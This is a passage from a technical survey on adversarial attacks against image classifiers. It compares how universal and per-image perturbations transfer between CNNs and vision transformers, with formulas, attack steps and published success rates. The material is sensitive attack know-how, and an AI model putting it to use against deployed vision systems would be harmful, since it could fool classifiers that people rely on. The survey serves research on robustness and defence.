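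On ImageNet, the method computed a pattern 13 times as fast as the older algorithm and reduced several networks' accuracy to below 20%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and 5,000 training images, the optimiser mattered a lot. Plain gradient steps reduced a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%, sign steps to 13.8%, and steps with momentum to 13.1%.

A faster attack also makes a better defence possible, because the defender can update v at every training step. Shafahi and colleagues alternated between improving the pattern and adjusting the network's weights to resist it. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 91.8% accuracy under universal perturbations, compared with 9.2% after normal training, and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. So retraining can work, at least on small images, if the pattern changes with the network instead of coming from a fixed pool of ten.

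### "Doubly universal"

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked on unseen images and, to some extent, on unseen networks. They computed a pattern on each of six CNNs and tested it on the other five, with fooling rates from 39.2% to 74.0%. The pattern from VGG-16 transferred best overall, with a fooling rate of at least 55.8% on every other network.

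A universal perturbation can work well on new images but much less well on other networks. The one computed on VGG-F fooled VGG-F on 93.7% of new images but VGG-16 on only 42.1%. Computing v over thousands of photographs prevents overfitting to any single photograph, but it doesn't reduce overfitting to the surrogate, because all the photographs pass through that same network.

All six networks were CNNs, and the Vision Transformer did not yet exist. The phrase "doubly universal" therefore rests on transfer within one family.

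### Fooling rates between CNNs and ViTs

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues computed universal perturbations on both kinds of model and tested every combination of source and victim. They used ε = 10/255 and ImageNet-like photographs from a 2017 competition. The table gives the percentage of images that each victim misclassified, with the error on clean images in the last row.

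| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 32.7 | 46.4 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 42.1 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 93.7 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 63.4 | 91.9 |
| None (clean images) | 9.3 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 7.0 |

Any wrong label counts as a success here, so the models' error on clean images has to be subtracted. The study also included two ResNets pre-trained on a huge collection of hashtagged photographs, which gives eight pairings of a CNN with a ViT. Patterns made on the CNNs left the ViTs with error rates of 11.6% to 13.5%, only 0.9 to 4.2 points above their clean error. Patterns made on the ViTs gave the CNNs error rates of 21.2% to 46.4%, or 17.5 to 33.7 points above clean. At this budget, the CNN patterns had almost no effect on the ViTs, and the asymmetry is much sharper once clean error is subtracted.

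White-box attacks on the ViTs reached rates of 93.9% and 84.8%, so effective universal perturbations existed within the same budget, but the attacker didn't find them using the CNN surrogates.

Benz and colleagues also ran I-FGSM, with a separate perturbation for each image and a larger budget of 16/255. Attacks from CNNs did slightly better this way, with error rates of 13.5% to 18.2% on the ViTs. From ViTs to CNNs, however, the universal perturbation caused more errors than I-FGSM in seven of the eight pairings, despite its smaller budget. The universal perturbation from ViT-B/16 made ResNet-50 misclassify 37.2% of the images, compared with 31.7% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM is a weak transfer attack, as its results between CNNs had already shown, and averaging over many images may reduce the attack's overfitting.

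Universal perturbations transferred far less well between the two ViTs than I-FGSM attacks did. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, the error rate was 84.7% with I-FGSM but 32.7% with universal perturbations, which is lower than the rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50. The smaller budget probably explains part of the drop. Self-attention may also contribute, because its weights differ from image to image. A universal perturbation can use only what stays the same across images, so it can't exploit the way two ViTs respond to a particular image, as a single-image attack can.

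Benz and colleagues tested two MLP-Mixers, which mix patches without attention. Every universal perturbation, whichever model it came from, gave both Mixers an error rate above 95%, for which they had no clear explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their I-FGSM test, in which images from the four CNNs, at the larger budget, gave the Mixers error rates of only 23.6% to 35.6%. The Mixers may have a special weakness to fixed patterns, but such a uniform rate could also come from a fault in the test. Testing random noise of the same size would have helped to tell which.

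#### FG-UAP

A second set of measurements comes from Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*. Their attack doesn't use the classification loss. It works on the features h(x), the numbers that the network passes to its last linear layer, and tries to make the features of the perturbed image point in a different direction from those of the clean one. The quantity to minimise is the cosine of the angle between them:

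$$\mathcal{L}_{FG}=\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+v)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x+v)\|}.$$

The rest is the mini-batch method, with an average over 32 images at each step. No labels are necessary.

Ye and colleagues chose this layer because of neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to give nearly the same features to all images of a category. If the images of a category sit close together in feature space, a pattern that moves one of them out of place should move most of the others as well. Their results support this. When they cut the number of training images from 50,000 to 1,000, one per category, the fooling rates on six CNNs fell by less than a percentage point. (The paper's description suggests that the 50,000 training images were also the test images. If so, the near-identical result with 1,000 means that the overlap did little to inflate the rates.)

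The transformers tested were three sizes of DeiT, a version of the ViT trained only on standard ImageNet. With ε = 10/255, the white-box fooling rates were 92.5% on DeiT-Ti (the smallest), 83.5% on DeiT-S and 85.6% on DeiT-B (the largest), compared with 91.5% to 98.5% on the CNNs. An earlier attack that compared the final scores instead of the features reached only 69.3% on DeiT-B.

They then tried every pattern on every other network. The table shows average fooling rates, computed from their full results without the white-box cases.

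| Surrogates | CNN victims | DeiT victims |
|---|---|---|
| Six CNNs | 63.1 | 20.4 |
| Three DeiTs | 42.3 | 28.7 |

The individual rates range from 12.7% to 32.3% from CNN to DeiT, and from 22.5% to 56.7% from DeiT to CNN. All of these networks were trained on the same images, so the asymmetry can't come from extra pre-training data, which was a concern with most of the 2021 comparisons.

A shared architecture helps the attacker whether the victim is a DeiT or a CNN. DeiT patterns had a fooling rate about 8 points higher than CNN patterns against other DeiTs, and CNN patterns had a rate about 21 points higher than DeiT patterns against other CNNs. But DeiT patterns also fooled CNNs more often than they fooled other DeiTs, which a barrier between the two families can't explain. The DeiTs seem harder to fool with any pattern from another network, which supports the view that the low fooling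 rate from CNNs to ViTs is partly due to the victim model.

AlexNet and the two VGG networks in the set of CNNs are old and easy to fool, so they raise the averages for CNN victims. When the two ResNets are the only CNNs counted, the rate is 31.6% from DeiT to CNN and 19.3% from CNN to DeiT. Transfer is still stronger from DeiT to CNN, but patterns from the DeiTs then fool ResNets and other DeiTs about equally often.

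CNN patterns fooled larger DeiT models less often, but larger DeiT models were better surrogates for attacking CNNs. All six CNN patterns had fooling rates between 25% and 33% on DeiT-Ti and between 12% and 16% on DeiT-B. Patterns from DeiT-B fooled every CNN more often than patterns from either smaller DeiT did.

#### The labels that perturbed images receive

A universal perturbation tends to make a model assign the same few labels to images of all kinds, even when the attacker hasn't targeted a particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this in 2016 and suggested that these "dominant labels" occupy large regions of the space of images.

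Ye and colleagues found that, with the pattern for VGG-16, 93.3% of all perturbed images received the label "brain coral". This was also the most frequent label for VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. On DeiT-B, 79.3% of perturbed images received a single label. Each of the nine networks gave the pattern, when shown alone as an image, the same label that it gave most often to perturbed images. The pattern thus seems to act as a strong image of one category that overrides the photograph it is added to.

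Each of the three DeiTs had a different dominant label, and none of these matched any CNN's dominant label. In the transfer tests, Ye and colleagues counted only whether the label changed, so their rates don't show whether a DeiT pattern pushes a CNN towards the DeiT's dominant label or just disrupts its prediction. Knowing this would help show whether the two networks share features.

### Attacks that use no photographs

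Data-free attacks compute a universal perturbation from the network alone. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) proposes one such attack, IntriUAP, which looks for the directions that a network's linear layers amplify most.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and this stretches some directions more than others. The direction that it stretches most is the matrix's first right singular vector, written here as s. IntriUAP follows the pattern through the linear layers, starting with δ₁ = v and setting δ_{k+1} = W_k δ_k, and tries to make it arrive at each layer pointing along that layer's most sensitive direction:

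$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k}\left|\langle\delta_k(v),\,s_k\rangle\right|.$$

The supporting theory covers networks whose nonlinear steps never enlarge the difference between two inputs. Yan and Tian show that the common steps in a CNN, such as max pooling and setting negative values to zero, meet this condition, so any amplification has to come from the linear layers. Their theorem limits the total amplification to the product of each layer's maximum. A real pattern may be amplified far less, because the direction one layer stretches most may not, after passing through that layer, line up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

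Standard self-attention doesn't meet the condition. It multiplies the tokens by weights that depend on the tokens, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the tokens get larger. The theory therefore doesn't cover ViTs, and Yan and Tian tested only CNNs, both as surrogates and as victims. With a budget of 10 levels, the white-box fooling rates ranged from 60.4% on GoogLeNet to 94.0% on AlexNet. When they tried each pattern on the other networks, the rates ranged from 28.2% to 85.7%, with the highest between the two VGGs.

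IntriUAP also works when the attacker has only the first part of a network. According to the abstract, the attack success rate falls by only 4% when the attacker has half of the linear layers. This is about right for GoogLeNet and for AlexNet, where the rate fell from 94.0% to 90.0%, but on VGG-16 it fell from 93.4% to 67.1%.

*TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), another data-free method, also targets CNNs. It aims to craft a perturbation from random noise that transfers better than earlier ones. High transfer rates in this work are evidence about transfer between CNNs and can't be assumed to hold for ViTs, because perturbations crafted on CNNs had little effect on ViTs in the measurements by Benz and colleagues.

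### IAM-UAP

*Inheritance Attention Matrix-Based Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Vision Transformers* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces IAM-UAP, a universal attack designed for transformers. The inheritance attention matrix represents how the network combines information from the whole sequence of patches, and the attacker chooses a perturbation to disrupt this process. The paper reports a "moderate attacking rate" on ViTs and finds that patch size affects how well a ViT resists universal attacks.

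The letter's abstract describes all this without giving the formula for the matrix or the objective, the perturbation budget, the names of the models or a figure for the "moderate" rate. It also leaves out whether larger or smaller patches are safer. "Inheritance" suggests that the matrix follows attention from each layer to the next, much as attention rollout does, but the wording alone doesn't establish that the two are the same.

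#### How a fixed pattern can redirect attention

Some algebra shows why one pattern could disturb attention in very different pictures. Write E for the matrix that turns patch x_i into a token, and p_i for the patch's position vector. If the attacker adds a universal perturbation, whose part in that patch is v_i, the token becomes

$$E(x_i+v_i)+p_i = E x_i+(p_i+E v_i).$$

Adding the pattern therefore has exactly the same effect as slightly shifting the network's position vectors, in the same way for every picture, provided that no pixel value hits the limits of its range. The attack can shift each patch's position vector separately, which fits with the square tiles that Benz and colleagues saw in their universal perturbations on ViTs.

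The first layer then computes queries and keys from the shifted tokens. Leaving aside the normalisation that ViTs apply before this step, the pattern adds a fixed vector a_i to each query and a fixed vector b_j to each key. The score that decides how much token i takes from token j, before the division by √d, becomes

$$(q_i+a_i)\cdot(k_j+b_j)=q_i\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot b_j+a_i\cdot k_j+a_i\cdot b_j.$$

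The last term is the same for every picture, so if the attacker can make it large for one patch, the network will attend to that patch more strongly whatever the picture shows. The exponential in the attention formula magnifies the effect. Suppose 197 tokens start with equal weights of about 0.5%. Adding 5 to one token's final score raises its weight to 43%, and the other 196 share the rest.

This gives an attacker a way to influence the model that depends little on the image's content. The argument is about ViTs in general and may not match how the IAM objective works in detail.

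#### Why the rate might be moderate

Redirecting attention doesn't always change the predicted label. A token's new content is a weighted average of the value vectors, so if every patch's value vector favours the correct label over some other label, the average does too, whatever the weights. The skip connections also carry each token's earlier content past the attention step unchanged. An attacker who disturbs only the weights therefore has to rely on patches that already favour different labels, or on changes that build up over many layers.

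It is hard to judge whether the rate was low compared with other attacks without knowing the figure and the perturbation budget. In white-box tests by Benz and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, attacks on the loss or on the final features fooled ViTs on more than 80% of images. If IAM-UAP did clearly worse at a similar budget, attention would seem to be a worse target than the final features.

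#### Patch size

Larger patches could make a Vision Transformer easier or harder to attack. A patch 32 pixels wide holds 3,072 values, compared with 768 for one 16 pixels wide, so the attacker can make four times as many coordinated changes to each token. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, this should make a token easier to shift. However, an image 224 pixels wide is divided into 196 of the smaller patches but only 49 of the larger ones, so smaller patches give the attacker more tokens from which to draw attention away.

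The fooling rates from the other two studies can't settle this, because their transformers all use 16-pixel patches. Comparing published ViTs with different patch sizes would still leave some doubt, since changing the patch size also changes the number of tokens, the amount of computation and often the clean accuracy.

The match between the pattern and the patch grid raises the question of what happens when someone moves or resizes the perturbed image. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested this on a ViT with small transformations, including rotations and shifts. A standard universal perturbation had a robust success rate of 2.0%, while one optimised to survive the transformations reached 88.5%. Results were similar on two CNNs, Inception and MobileNet, so the patch grid can't be the main reason for the fragility. But the results do show that a standard pattern depends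 on precise alignment, which transfer between models with different input sizes is likely to disrupt.

#### Attention in IAM-UAP and in SAGA

IAM-UAP and SAGA both use a ViT's attention, but for different purposes. SAGA uses it only to weight the ViT's gradient and does not try to change the attention itself.

In IAM-UAP, the attacker tries to change the attention. The objective includes the attention matrix, so the attacker has to calculate how each pixel value of the perturbation v affects the attention weights and adjust v accordingly. SAGA multiplies ∂L/∂x by a map φ, while an attack on attention follows the derivative, with respect to v, of some function of the attention matrix.

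SAGA also attacks a CNN and a ViT together, whereas Hu and colleagues compute their perturbation on transformers alone. Their abstract reports no test with a CNN as surrogate or victim, so IAM-UAP provides no measured rate of transfer between the two architectures.

It is unclear whether such a pattern would transfer to CNNs, which have no attention matrix to disturb. However, FG-UAP targets only a DeiT's internal features and still fools CNNs on 22.5% to 56.7% of images, even though their features are quite different. Transfer would depend largely on whether the pattern that disrupts attention also contains something that looks like an object to a CNN. Testing this directly would only require adding the finished pattern to some photographs and running a ResNet on them.

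#### Later attacks on how models combine information

Attackers have since applied the idea behind IAM-UAP to larger systems. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues present LAMP, a universal attack on multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. These models can process several images at once, and LAMP uses a constraint on attention to stop them from combining information across the images. IAM-UAP instead disrupts the links between patches of a single image.

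An attacker can also target a transformer's value vectors, which carry the content that attention averages. Changing them avoids the limit described above, because the average of altered values can favour a wrong label even if the attention weights stay the same. In the vision encoders of large vision-language models, the weakness to universal perturbations appears to be concentrated in a few components, especially the value vectors of the middle layers. A CNN has no value vectors, so a high success rate against these encoders wouldn't by itself show that the same perturbation fools a CNN.

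## 2021 to 2024: attacks redesigned to cross architectures

Researchers who redesigned transfer attacks from 2021 on mostly blamed low transfer on perturbations overfitting to the surrogate model. If they are right, the attacker has to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate, even if that makes it less effective against the surrogate itself.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023), Ma, Li and colleagues used three CNNs to make adversarial images from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 16/255, and tested them on five transformers. Depending on the surrogate, FGSM fooled the transformers an average of 19.7% to 22.6% of the time, and PGD only 10.3% to 12.8%. The gap fits the diagnosis of overfitting, but PGD's settings may also have contributed. In a smaller test from the same study, with Inception v4 as surrogate and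 ViT-L as target, a plain iterative attack did slightly better than a single-step one (17.8% against 15.8%).

Methods that improved transfer between CNNs didn't always help on transformers. One of them averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere and responds to a shifted pattern in much the same way. A ViT has less of this shift invariance built in. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the method between transformers and reported an average success rate of 20.9%, down from 26.2% with plain I-FGSM.

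Some of the new attacks average the gradient over altered copies of the image. Others change how the gradient passes back through the surrogate.

### What averaging does to one pixel

Suppose the attacker makes four slightly altered copies of an image and, for each copy, computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to one pixel value of the original. The gradients are +5, −2, −3 and −4. Using only the first copy, the attacker would raise the pixel value, but the average is −1, so the attacker lowers it. Only one copy gave a positive gradient, so that gradient probably depended on a detail that matters less to other networks.

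The average can have a different sign from most of the gradients. If the first gradient were +11, the average would be +0.5, and the attacker would raise the value even though the other three gradients are negative.

The effect of averaging builds up over many steps. Each step stays the same size because the attacker uses only the sign of the average gradient. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a common setting for ε = 16/255, a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time changes by 16 levels. Where the copies' gradients nearly cancel, the sign is likely to change from one step to the next, and six steps up and four down raise the value by only 3.2 levels. Most of the perturbation therefore ends up on pixels where the copies' gradients have the same sign.

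### SSM: altering the frequencies

The spectrum simulation attack (SSM) comes from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture, with one number for the strength of each pattern. The altered copy is

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\mathcal{D}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{D}(x+\xi)\odot M\right),$$

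where D is the transform, ξ is random noise and M holds one random factor for each wave pattern.

At each step, the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels to the current image and transforms the result into wave patterns. The attacker then multiplies the strength of each pattern by a separate random number between 0.5 and 1.5, converts the result back into an image and computes the surrogate's gradient. The attacker does this 20 times, averages the gradients and takes one sign step.

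Long and colleagues chose frequencies because they found that the effect of each wave pattern on the loss varied greatly from network to network. Networks differ less in which regions of a picture they tend to rely on, since the object is in the same place for all of them. Randomly changing the strengths of the wave patterns is therefore a way to make one surrogate behave like several. When the researchers applied the noise and random factors directly to the pixels instead, the average success rate with Inception v3 as surrogate fell by 15 percentage points. Transforming the whole image also worked better than cutting it into small blocks first.

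With ε = 16/255, ten steps and momentum, SSM images made on Inception v3 fooled ResNet-152 81.0% of the time, compared with 40.6% for momentum alone. SSM images made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception v3 88.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for momentum alone. SSM computes 20 gradients per step instead of the momentum method's one.

Long and colleagues ran their main tests on CNNs and on defences built for them, so these figures don't include a CNN-to-ViT rate. The idea should carry over to ViTs if, as Shao and colleagues had argued, CNNs and ViTs use different frequencies, but the original results can't confirm this.

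### DeCoWA: bending the picture

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCoWA, an attack designed to transfer between model families. DeCoWA makes copies of the image by elastic deformation, which shifts different parts of the picture by different amounts. The surrogate has to classify an object whose local details have changed. The attacker computes the gradient on the deformed copy and traces it back to the original image's pixels.

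A random warp can distort an object so badly that the gradient reflects little of the original object. DeCoWA therefore adjusts the strength and direction of the warp to keep the overall content recognisable. Lin and colleagues report that images made this way on CNNs seriously reduced the performance of transformers, and that the attack also worked from transformers to CNNs. They also tested it on video and audio recognition.

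*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) provides independent support for limiting the warp. It compares several transformations with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Unconstrained elastic deformation reached a success rate of less than 70% even at its best strength, over ten points below a change of perspective, which keeps straight lines straight. This result supports DeCoWA's reason for constraining the warp but does not show how well DeCoWA's own constraint works.

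*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) later reran DeCoWA. With three different CNNs as surrogates, the attack fooled five ViT-type models between 43.7% and 78.8% of the time. With a transformer as surrogate, it fooled six CNNs between 71.7% and 83.7% of the time. Transfer was still generally easier from transformer to CNN than the reverse, but the CNN-to-ViT rates were far above those of 2021.

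### MIG: averaging along a path from black

Momentum integrated gradients (MIG), the attack that Ma and colleagues proposed, borrows a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. Integrated gradients score each pixel value by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b, usually plain black, to the actual image x:

$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(b+t(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

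Here f is the probability that the model gives to a label. At every step, the attacker computes the gradient at 20 points along the path, averages them and multiplies the result by x − b. The attacker then adds this to a running sum, as in MI-FGSM, and moves each pixel value according to the sign of the sum. Ma and colleagues used 25 steps. (The printed algorithm adds the sign. If f is the probability of the correct label, this would make the model more confident of the right answer, so the attacker has to subtract the sign or put a loss in place of f.)

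With a black baseline, the points on the path are darker versions of the image. The factor x − b is then never negative, so it can't change the sign of the averaged gradient. In effect, the attacker averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, with brightness from 5% to 100%. MIG therefore closely resembles an older attack on CNNs that averages gradients over scaled copies of the image.

Ma and colleagues give a different explanation for the method's success. They point out that two networks with identical outputs for every input also have identical integrated gradients, however different their internal workings, and argue that this helps attacks transfer. But the same is true of ordinary gradients, which also depend only on how the output changes with the input, so this property can't explain why MIG does better than an attack that uses ordinary gradients. They also observe that integrated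 gradients look more alike from model to model, which is a more plausible reason.

MIG images made on VGG-19 fooled the five transformers 50.6% of the time, compared with 57.2% for those made on MNAS (a small CNN) and 63.0% for those made on Inception v4. These rates were roughly twice those for MI-FGSM. Larger ViTs were still harder to fool. Images made on Inception v4 fooled ViT-S 73.0% of the time, ViT-B 62.5% and ViT-L 49.4%. In the opposite direction, images made on DeiT-B fooled three CNNs 81.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for MI-FGSM.

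Both parts of the attack contributed. From Inception v4 to ViT-L, momentum with ordinary gradients reached 16.8%, integrated gradients without momentum 27.4%, and the combination 50.3%. The combined attack requires 500 gradients per image.

Ma and colleagues also tried using two surrogates at once, VGG-19 and DeiT-S. When they blended the two models' integrated gradients at every step, the images fooled other CNNs 90.0% of the time and other transformers 92.5%. When they computed a perturbation on each model separately and then combined the two, the rates were only 73.8% and 87.6%. SAGA also blends gradients at every step, which lets the attacker correct the image whenever progress against one model undoes progress against the other.

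### SGM: favouring the skip connections

The skip gradient method (SGM) changes the backward pass rather than the image. The backward pass carries the gradient from the loss back to the pixels. ResNets and ViTs both have skip connections, so the method applies to both. *Skip Connections Matter* introduced it for CNNs in 2020, and *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended it to transformers.

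A block with a skip connection turns its input z into z + f(z). By the chain rule, the gradient passes back through the block as a factor of 1 + ∂f/∂z, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and ∂f/∂z from the block's own computation. SGM multiplies the second part by a number γ between 0 and 1. Over n blocks, this gives

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\prod_{l=1}^{n}\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial z_{l-1}}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

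Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route the gradient can take through the network. A route that passes through k blocks and skips the rest has weight γ^k. With γ = 0.6, the value in the 2024 study, a route keeps 60% of its weight if it passes through one block, 21.6% if it passes through three, and less than 0.03% if it passes through all 16 in ResNet-50. The forward pass and the predictions stay the same, and the attack takes no extra time.

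In a ViT, the attacker applies γ to both the attention step and the small network after it.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) attributes the improvement to low-level information, which skip connections carry past the later blocks and which different networks are more likely to share. Some of the evidence comes from attacks made on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG-19, where removing the gradient through the last two blocks raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. Removing the gradient through every block would leave too little information about the image, so γ has to stay above 0.

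Wang, Mo and colleagues added SGM to many existing attacks, using 5,000 ImageNet images, ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives some success rates, in per cent, for attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate on transformers or transformer hybrids. SIA alters each block of the image in a different way, and RFA changes the surrogate's parameters instead of the attack algorithm.

| Attack | ConViT-B | TNT-S | Visformer-S |
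|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.8 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| PGD with SGM | 7.9 | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| SIA | 6.6 | 29.2 | 27.9 |
| SIA with SGM | 12.4 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| RFA | 36.8 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| RFA with SGM | 51.4 | 76.2 | 73.3 |

SGM helped in every case, but PGD with SGM still fooled ConViT-B only 7.9% of the time. RFA without SGM did much better than PGD or SIA with it. In these tests, at least, the choice of surrogate parameters mattered more than how the gradient passed through the surrogate.

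SGM improved transfer only slightly from a ViT to a CNN. PGD images made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-152 8.0% of the time, and SGM raised this to 10.3%. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) criticises attacks built on a model's internal parts, such as skip connections, because they work well for specific architectures but often overfit. The ViT-B results fit this criticism better than the ResNet-50 results do.

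Two of the published results look like mistakes. PGD with SGM has a 99.98% success rate when transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, higher than that of every stronger attack in the same table. With ViT-B as surrogate, all ten scores for one SGM combination are identical to those for a different attack with a rival add-on, probably because somebody copied the wrong row.

Wang and his co-authors also offer a proof, for a model with only two inputs and one block, that some γ below 1 aligns the gradient better with the direction in which images become less like the training data. The proof also restricts the block's curvature. It may explain SGM's success, but it is far from a proof about ResNets or ViTs.

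### From transformer to CNN: leaving out attention

Attackers who start from a transformer have an extra source of overfitting, because attention weights change with the image. By the product rule, a small change in the image changes a token's weighted average of values, z_i = Σ a_ij v_j, by

$$dz_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j+\sum_j v_j\,da_{ij}.$$

The first sum is the effect of changing what each token contains, with the attention weights held fixed. The second is the effect of changing the weights. Wei and colleagues' Pay No Attention (PNA) attack drops the second sum on the backward pass. The network still computes its attention weights normally, but the attacker treats them as constants when working out how to change the pixels.

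PNA takes the opposite approach to IAM-UAP, which is designed to disturb attention. Wei and colleagues argue that how attention reacts to a perturbation is highly specific to each model, so an attack that exploits this reaction won't work well on other models.

The attack combines PNA with PatchOut, which randomly selects 130 of the 196 patches at each step and adds only those patches' part of the perturbation to the image. This prevents the perturbation from depending on all the patches together. A third change adds a term to the objective that rewards perturbations with a larger Euclidean norm, still within ε.

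The table gives I-FGSM's average success rate, in per cent, with each change. The attacks used ViT-B/16 as surrogate and ran for ten steps on 2,000 images with ε = 16/255.

| Changes to I-FGSM | Transformer victims | CNN victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| Size term | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 |
| PatchOut and size term | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 |

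PNA was the most effective single change against both CNNs and other ViTs, so the gradient through a ViT's attention weights transfers badly to both. CNNs' lack of attention therefore doesn't fully explain the problem. The attention weights of different ViTs apparently react differently to the same perturbation.

The combined attack probably succeeds partly because it uses more of the permitted budget. PatchOut selects each patch in about two thirds of the steps, so over ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel value would move at most 10.6 levels on average, well short of the permitted 16. The size term can move pixels further. When a patch is left out of a step, its only gradient comes from this term and points in the direction its pixels have already moved, so a sign step pushes them further that way. This would explain why the size term and PatchOut work so well together.

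Averaged over four surrogates, the combined attack fooled four CNNs 42.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for I-FGSM and 35.6% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum raised the rate to 48.8%. Wei and colleagues label the momentum comparison as a test of ViT-B/16 alone, but its 35.6% baseline matches the average over all four surrogates, so it's unclear which surrogates the 48.8% covers.

### TGR: removing the extreme token gradients

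Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, looked for unstable gradients throughout the transformer. They use the term "token gradient" for the gradient of the loss with respect to one token's content at some point in the network. A few tokens often have far larger gradients than the rest. Zhang and colleagues regard these extreme values as specific to one model and think they lead the attack to a poor local maximum of the loss.

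Token gradient regularisation (TGR) changes the gradients at three places in every layer: the attention weights, the step that computes queries, keys and values, and the small network after attention. At each place, the attacker first multiplies the gradients by a scaling factor. For the last two, the attacker then finds the tokens with the k highest and k lowest gradients and sets those gradients to zero. Each attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens, so for the attention weights the attacker finds the entries with the most extreme gradients and sets the gradients in their entire rows and columns to zero. The remaining gradients pass back to the layer below, and the attacker uses the gradients that reach the pixels to take an ordinary sign step.

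If five tokens have gradients of +9, +2, +1, −1 and −7, TGR with k = 1 removes the +9 and the −7. The perturbation then follows the three smaller gradients, which would otherwise have had little influence.

Zhang and colleagues report that TGR beat the best earlier attack by an average of 8.8 points when transferring to other transformers and 6.2 points when transferring to CNNs. These gains suggest that the weakness isn't confined to attention weights, since TGR also changes the gradients elsewhere in each layer.

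### ATT: keeping some of what TGR removes

A large gradient may be peculiar to the surrogate, but it may also mark a feature that matters to many models. In 2024, Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, objected that TGR throws away both. Their adaptive token tuning attack (ATT) shrinks the largest token gradient instead of deleting it, multiplying it by

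$$\gamma+\lambda\left(1-\sqrt{\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}}\right).$$

Φ_l is the variance of the token gradients in layer l, and Φ_{l+1} is the variance in the layer above. The second term shrinks the gradient in layer l further when Φ_l is larger than Φ_{l+1}, so that the variance changes smoothly from layer to layer.

At the chosen settings, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the adaptive part barely changes the factor. If one layer's variance is nine times the next layer's, the factor is 0.48 instead of 0.50. Ming and colleagues found that a larger λ made the variances smoother but didn't always improve transfer, and they acknowledge that the link between lower variance and better transfer has no theoretical support. So it's doubtful that ATT works by smoothing the variance.

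ATT also cuts off the gradient through attention in the deeper layers and weakens it in the earlier ones. Ming and colleagues argue that attention in early layers responds to generic properties of an image, while deeper attention is more specific to the model. They found that cutting off the deeper gradient helped with three surrogates but not with Visformer-S, a shallow model.

The third component is a more selective form of PatchOut. The attacker estimates each patch's importance from the surrogate's features and gradients, and drops unimportant patches more often. The attack drops few patches in the first steps and more in later ones. Compared with random PatchOut, this raised ATT's average success on undefended CNNs by 2.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the surrogate.

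The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four undefended CNNs. Ming and colleagues used ε = 16/255 and ten steps, and added momentum to every attack.

| Attack | ViT-B/16 | PiT-B | CaiT-S/24 | Visformer-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.0 | 32.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| SGM | 27.8 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 37.4 |
| PNA | 38.8 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| TGR | 42.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| ATT, no patch dropping | 49.8 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 77.1 |
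| ATT, complete | 54.1 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 84.4 |

The surrogate makes about as much difference as the attack. The complete ATT fooled the CNNs 84.4% of the time when the images were made on Visformer-S, but only 54.1% when they were made on ViT-B/16. Visformer-S contains convolutional layers, and PiT-B shrinks its grid of tokens by pooling, as many CNNs do with their features. Resemblance to CNNs can't fully explain the difference, though, because CaiT-S/24, a deeper transformer with neither convolutional layers nor pooling of this kind, also did well. A high average over these four surrogates therefore doesn't mean that images made on a plain ViT will usually fool a CNN.

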